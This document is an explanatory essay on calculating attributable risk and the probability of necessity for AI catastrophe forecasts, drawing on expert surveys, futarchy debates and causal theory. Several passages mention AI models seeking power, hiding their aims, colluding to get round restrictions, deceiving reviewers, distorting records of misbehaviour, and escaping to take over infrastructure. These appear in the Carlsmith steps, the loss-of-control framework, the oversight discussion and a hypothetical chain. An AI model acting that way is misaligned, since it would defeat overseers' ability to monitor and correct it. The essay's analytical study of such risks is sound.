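In the rapid world, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. This share is not a FAR. Some forecasters argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. By that reasoning, AI's share would approach 1 even if AI made no catastrophe more likely, because AI would be involved in nearly all of them, as electricity is in almost every modern war.

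Governments can require safeguards, though nobody directly controls the speed of progress. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With AI that capable, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies guarded their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The FAR for lacking these safeguards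 is 1 − 0.4/1.25 = 0.68, and the difference in risk is 0.85 percentage points a year.

The same experts put the risk at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The 0.3 percent is their overall estimate, which already allows for some chance that AI reaches that level, so using it as p0 gives a FAR of 0.80, which is too low. If they thought AI had a 10 percent chance of reaching that level, the p0 consistent with their answers would be (0.3 − 0.1 × 1.5)/0.9 = 0.17 percent, and the FAR would be 0.89. The single probabilities that public figures give for an AI catastrophe are also neither p1 nor p0, because each averages over all the policies that the speaker thinks likely.

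### Multiplying the steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones. The first three steps are that it becomes possible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (0.65), that there are strong incentives to build them (0.8), and that it is much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy (0.4). The last three are that some of these systems seek power in highly damaging ways (0.65), that this grows until humanity permanently loses power (0.4), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (0.95). The product is about 0.05. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 0.1.

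When a policy changes only one step in a product like this, its FAR doesn't depend on the other steps. For example, if better research lowered the third number from 0.4 to 0.2, the total would halve, so the FAR for the missing research would be 0.5. A sceptic who thinks the other five steps are together ten times less likely would also get 0.5. But the research would lower the risk by 2.6 percentage points on Carlsmith's numbers and by 0.26 on the sceptic's.

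People miscalculate the probability of a series of events when they multiply the probabilities of the steps but forget that each step depends on the earlier ones. Suppose two safeguards each fail in 10 percent of cases. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 percent of cases. If the second fails in half the cases where the first does, perhaps because the same AI model runs both, both fail in 5 percent.

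*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine far more detailed models, each for one kind of cyberattack, such as ransomware against smaller companies. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each stage. If either of two independent techniques would be enough for a stage, the model calculates that stage's probability as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which allows for overdetermination.

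The baseline assumes that attackers use little or no AI, so it serves as p0. A second estimate assumes they have the best AI of 2025, and a third assumes an AI that can do every task in two tests of hacking skill. For the ransomware model, nine cybersecurity experts gave their best guesses and ranges, discussed them and revised them. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round, so for the full set of models the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. They then drew values at random from the ranges to find the spread of the total. In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 raised the risk above the baseline.

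The output is expected damage per year, so 1 minus the ratio of baseline damage to total damage gives the share of damage that AI adds, not the probability that AI was necessary for a particular attack. The inputs are also unreliable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could find out exactly where they disagree.

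*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, defends estimating risk in steps over asking experts only for the final risk, because a single figure doesn't show which factors the risk comes from. This is a good reason to calculate a FAR in steps too, since a policy usually affects only some of them.

There isn't even a historical baseline for loss of control over AI. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives AI models a risk score and tests whether it predicts their failures in contained scenarios, since nobody can safely observe the real event. In these scenarios a model might extend its own abilities without permission, sabotage other agents, hide its aims or join with other models to get round restrictions. A failure rate from such a test could supply one factor in a product of probabilities. Estimating how often models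 will have similar opportunities outside the tests, and what would follow, still requires judgement.

### Simulated worlds

A simulation can supply both probabilities, as it does for heat waves. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for simulated online communities whose users are language models. In the paper's hypothetical example, a researcher runs 1,000 discussions with and without a bot that answers the first uncivil message. Severe harassment follows in 8 percent of discussions with the bot and 30 percent without it. Treating the bot's absence as the cause gives a PN of 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73 and a PS of (0.30 − 0.08)/0.92 = 0.24. Exogeneity holds, as in the climate simulations, but monotonicity is less certain because a patronising bot might provoke some users.

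Goyal and colleagues call such results "simulator-conditional" and consider a simulator adequate if its p1 and p0 are close to the real ones. Researchers can check this for online communities, where platforms ban users and change rules, but not for a global catastrophe. As with climate models, running the simulator more times would not correct its mistakes.

Simulation can still show how a process might behave. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models a contest in which people need AI's help to build monitors for AI. If oversight falls behind, people lose the help they need to catch up, and the loss of control becomes permanent. In a system like this, PN for a small lapse could be close to 1 near the tipping point and close to 0 elsewhere, so an average over all runs would describe few of them. EleutherAI accepts that deceptive AI might break the regularities the model relies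 on, but argues that such an AI could distort the record of observed misbehaviour more easily than the actual rates at which misbehaviour escapes and spreads.

### Competitive pressure

Even perfectly accurate probabilities can give the wrong FAR. Suppose competitive pressure between AI companies is present in half of all possible futures. It makes weak oversight 90 percent likely, compared with 10 percent where there is no pressure. It also makes catastrophe more likely directly, because companies test less and deploy sooner. Under pressure, the risk is 4 percent with weak oversight and 3 percent with strong oversight. Without pressure, the risks are 1 percent and 0.5 percent. In 20,000 possible futures, the catastrophes are distributed like this:

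| | Weak oversight | Strong oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | 360 of 9,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| No pressure | 10 of 1,000 | 45 of 9,000 |
| All futures | 370 of 10,000 (3.7%) | 75 of 10,000 (0.75%) |

A forecaster who compares futures with weak oversight to futures with strong oversight gets

naive FAR = 1 − 0.0075/0.037 = 0.80

This attributes much of the pressure's effect to weak oversight, because the pressure is present in 90% of futures with weak oversight and 10% of those with strong oversight.

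To find the effect of oversight itself, we set it to the same level in all 20,000 futures and leave the pressure alone. With weak oversight everywhere, there are 400 catastrophes under pressure and 100 without it, so p1 is 500/20,000 = 0.025. With strong oversight everywhere, there are 300 and 50, so p0 is 350/20,000 = 0.0175. Then

FAR from setting oversight = 1 − 0.0175/0.025 = 0.30

PN concerns only the 370 futures in which weak oversight was present and catastrophe followed. If the 9,000 futures with pressure and weak oversight had had strong oversight instead, 3 percent of them, or 270, would still have ended in catastrophe. So would 0.5 percent of the 1,000 without pressure, or 5. Under monotonicity, strong oversight would therefore have averted 370 − 275 = 95 of the catastrophes:

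PN = 95/370 = 0.26

PN is below 0.30 because almost all of the 370 catastrophes happened under pressure, where strong oversight prevents only a quarter of them. Tian and Pearl's correction for confounding gives the same answer: 0.80 + (0.0075 − 0.0175)/0.0185 = 0.26, where 0.0185 is the probability that oversight is weak and a catastrophe happens. Without monotonicity, 0.26 is only a lower bound.

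The error in the risk difference is just as large. Strong oversight would remove 2.95 percentage points of risk according to the naive comparison, but imposing it on every company would remove 0.75. A government that relied on the first figure would get about a quarter of the benefit it expected. It might also overlook the better policy of removing the pressure, which would lower the risk from 2.5 percent to 1 percent even with weak oversight everywhere.

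One can avoid the error by asking forecasters for each of the four risks and for the probability of pressure, then using that probability to weight the two levels of pressure the same way in p1 and p0. This works only if the forecasters have thought of every important common cause.

### A forecast given a policy

When forecasters estimate the risk of catastrophe given that a government adopts a policy, they should also consider what they could infer about the world from its adoption. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an alarming AI incident, and a safety law passes in 90 percent of futures with an incident and 10 percent of those without. After an incident, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent without the law and 6 percent with it. Without an incident, the risks are 0.5 percent and 0.3 percent. The law cuts the risk by 40 percent in both cases. Yet an accurate forecaster would put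 the risk at 4.2 percent if the law passes and 0.8 percent if it doesn't, because the law mostly passes in futures that are already dangerous.

This problem has come up in a long debate about futarchy, a proposal to choose policies using betting markets. People bet on an outcome and get their money back if the policy isn't adopted. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes an invented case in which the election of Hillary Clinton and a nuclear attack on the United States both depend on whether Kim Jong-un is still in power. The market then links the election to the attack for a reason that shouldn't influence a voter.

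*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay by the blogger Dynomight, argues that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision. Suppose a market will choose one of two coins to flip, and a bet on the chosen coin pays $1 for heads. Coin A has a 60 percent chance of heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, and you think there is a 59 percent chance that side is heads. Coin A is the better choice, but a bet on B is worth more to you, because if other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall, the market will choose A, and you will get your money back. So the price of B reflects its value in the cases where the market would choose it.

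The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, replied that bets and decisions should use the same kind of conditional probability, but he did not take a position on which kind. Another commenter argued that the distortion mostly affects options that the market is unlikely to choose, so the market might still pick the best one. That would help someone who only wants to rank the options, but it is less useful for calculating a FAR, which also requires an accurate probability for the rejected option.

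Randomisation would solve the problem, as it does in medicine. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that traders have an incentive to report their true conditional forecasts if the decision is partly random and every option has some chance of being selected. The rule can still strongly favour the option that looks best. But a government would have to be willing to adopt the worse policy on AI if it were drawn, and traders who bet correctly on human extinction could not be paid.

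The survey about rapid and slow progress raises the same difficulty. A race between companies or countries could both speed up AI and weaken oversight, in which case some of the fivefold increase is due to the race. Progress might also be rapid because making AI safe turned out to be easy, and the comparison would then understate the effect of rapid progress. Forecasters could get closer to a causal answer by considering an accidental change of policy, such as a court striking down a law on a technicality.

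### Disagreement about the safer world

Suppose everyone accepts that the risk with weak oversight is 3 percent, and they have removed any confounding. The FAR still depends on what they believe about strong oversight:

| Risk with strong oversight (p0) | FAR | p1 − p0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 2.9 points |
| 0.5% | 0.83 | 2.5 points |
| 1% | 0.67 | 2 points |
| 2% | 0.33 | 1 point |
| 3% | 0 | 0 points |

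The first row might be the view of someone who thinks human reviewers would catch nearly every dangerous action. The last might be the view of someone who thinks an AI capable of causing a catastrophe could deceive any reviewer. These two people agree on how much danger we are in but disagree about whether oversight would help. At a p1 of 3 percent, a difference of 0.3 percentage points in p0 changes the FAR by 0.1.

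Experts disagree by far more than that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. A quarter of the answers were 0.005 percent or lower and a quarter were 1 percent or higher, a 200-fold difference between the two cutoffs.

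Averaging does not remove the disagreement, because the result depends on what we average. Suppose one forecaster gives a p1 of 10 percent and a p0 of 9 percent, and another gives 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent. Their FARs are 0.1 and 0.9, which average 0.5. If we average their probabilities first, p1 is 5.05 percent, p0 is 4.505 percent and the FAR is 0.11. The second method gives almost no weight to the forecaster who thinks the risk is small. That is reasonable for estimating how many catastrophes a policy would prevent, but it hides that forecaster's view that the policy would remove most of the risk.

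### A large share of a small risk

A factor's FAR can be close to 1 even when the risk is tiny. If a factor raises the probability of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in ten million, its FAR is 0.99. A factor that raises the probability from 9 percent to 10 percent has a FAR of only 0.10, but removing it would reduce the probability by about 100,000 times as much. Choosing between policies therefore requires the difference p1 − p0, as it did for open-weights releases.

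Whether a difference in probability is trivial depends on the size of the harm and on what would be lost by removing the difference. If an event would kill all eight billion people, a difference of one in ten million corresponds to about 800 expected deaths. A cheap precaution could be worth taking to prevent them, but an expensive one would compete with other ways of saving lives. A policy that delays useful medical research might cause more deaths than it prevents.

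The overall level of risk matters too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5 percent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A government can use such thresholds to decide when to look for a remedy, but not which remedy to adopt, since a given policy might only lower a 5 percent risk to 4.99 percent.

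### Why rare events make PN high

A theorem from 2026 shows that a high PN is easy to come by when the event is rare. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, use an "explanation score" that compares the probability of the event once the factor is set, p1, with its ordinary probability P(Y):

score = 1 − log p1/log P(Y)

The score is 1 if the factor makes the event certain and 0 if it leaves the probability unchanged. Under exogeneity and monotonicity,

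PN ≥ 1 − P(Y)^score = 1 − P(Y)/p1

In one of their examples, an event has a probability of one in a trillion, and the factor raises this to one in a hundred. The score is 0.83 and PS is only about 0.01, but PN is at least 0.9999999999. PN is this high because anything else that could have produced such a rare event is itself rare, and so is unlikely to have been present on the same occasion. With the biosecurity experts' figures of 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent with the more capable AI, the score is only 0.28, but PN is at least 0.80.

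This supports looking for causes that greatly raise the probability of a disaster, because removing them would probably have prevented it. But the result depends on its assumptions. In the example of competitive pressure, P(Y) is 445/20,000, or 2.2 percent. Someone who ignored the confounding and used 3.7 percent for p1 would conclude that PN is at least 0.40, when it is 0.26. The argument about coincidence also fails if the absence of the first cause brings about a second, as when attackers switch to another model.

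Haghighat and Janzing apply the score to whole chains of events, which offers a way to check stories about how a catastrophe might happen. A chain gets a high score only if all its events are likely once the root causes have occurred. They asked a language model to explain how an imaginary man became homeless and then asked it, in separate conversations, how likely each link was. The model's estimates were 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2 for the links and 0.0005 for the overall chance of long-term homelessness, which gave the chain a score of only 0.29. The weakest link was between losing his flat and having no family support, because his illness would have better explained the lack of support.

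The same test could apply to a forecaster's account of an AI catastrophe. Suppose she puts the overall risk at 3 percent and expects the catastrophe to happen because a company skips its safety tests, a dangerous model goes unnoticed, and the model escapes and takes over vital infrastructure. She gives a probability of 0.1 that skipped tests would lead to an unnoticed dangerous model, 0.05 that the model would then escape, and 0.1 that it would then take over the infrastructure. The product is 0.0005, or 0.05 percent, which is far below 3 percent, so the score is negative. Either most of her 3 percent comes from other routes or some of her numbers are wrong. An account that passes the test could still be false, since consistent probabilities can be mistaken.

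Haghighat and Janzing would not build explanations on PN alone. They prefer claims about what usually follows when someone sets the factor to a given value, because other people can test those claims.

### Whether to use such numbers

An expert quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) dismisses forecasts of doom, saying that people are "just giving you their gut feeling". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the usual defence, that these probabilities are degrees of belief, which people can update as evidence arrives. The paper also acknowledges that experts may overestimate the probability of whatever has recently been in the news.

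Forecasts about AI have done poorly in at least one direct test. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were known, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 12 percent of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI as well. These predictions imply a FAR of 0.56 for access to AI. In the trial, 6.6 percent completed the tasks with the internet alone and 5.2 percent with AI as well. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8 and 16 percent, and virologists did worst, predicting 30 and 40 percent. After learning the results, the forecasters who took part again lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

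Conditional forecasts may not even predict what experts will believe once the condition is met. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the yearly risk at 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test, and most thought this would not happen until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had met this condition by April 2025. Later that year, Parry and colleagues surveyed a panel using a slightly broader definition of the harm, and its median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 percent. The two panels had different members, so the difference need not mean that any expert was inconsistent, but a FAR of 0.80 based on the first panel's answers now looks doubtful.

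A report on a survey can also misstate the question that was asked. *Introducing LEAP*, a discussion of the panel behind the progress scenarios, records that an early report presented 23 percent as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the report after readers objected.

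These are strong reasons to distrust any single elicited FAR, but a government that refuses to use numbers still has to make the judgement. If it leaves oversight weak, it is acting as if p1 − p0 were too small to justify strengthening it. Writing down a range for the difference lets others challenge it, and sometimes shows that a disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Suppose p1 for extinction is 3 percent and the most sceptical adviser puts p0 at 2.8 percent. Even by that adviser's estimate, strong oversight would prevent 16 million expected deaths, so the advisers could all support the policy although their FARs might run from 0.07 to 0.97. If the most sceptical adviser instead puts p0 at 3 percent, the range includes no benefit at all, and the government can't decide from these estimates without evidence about whether oversight works.
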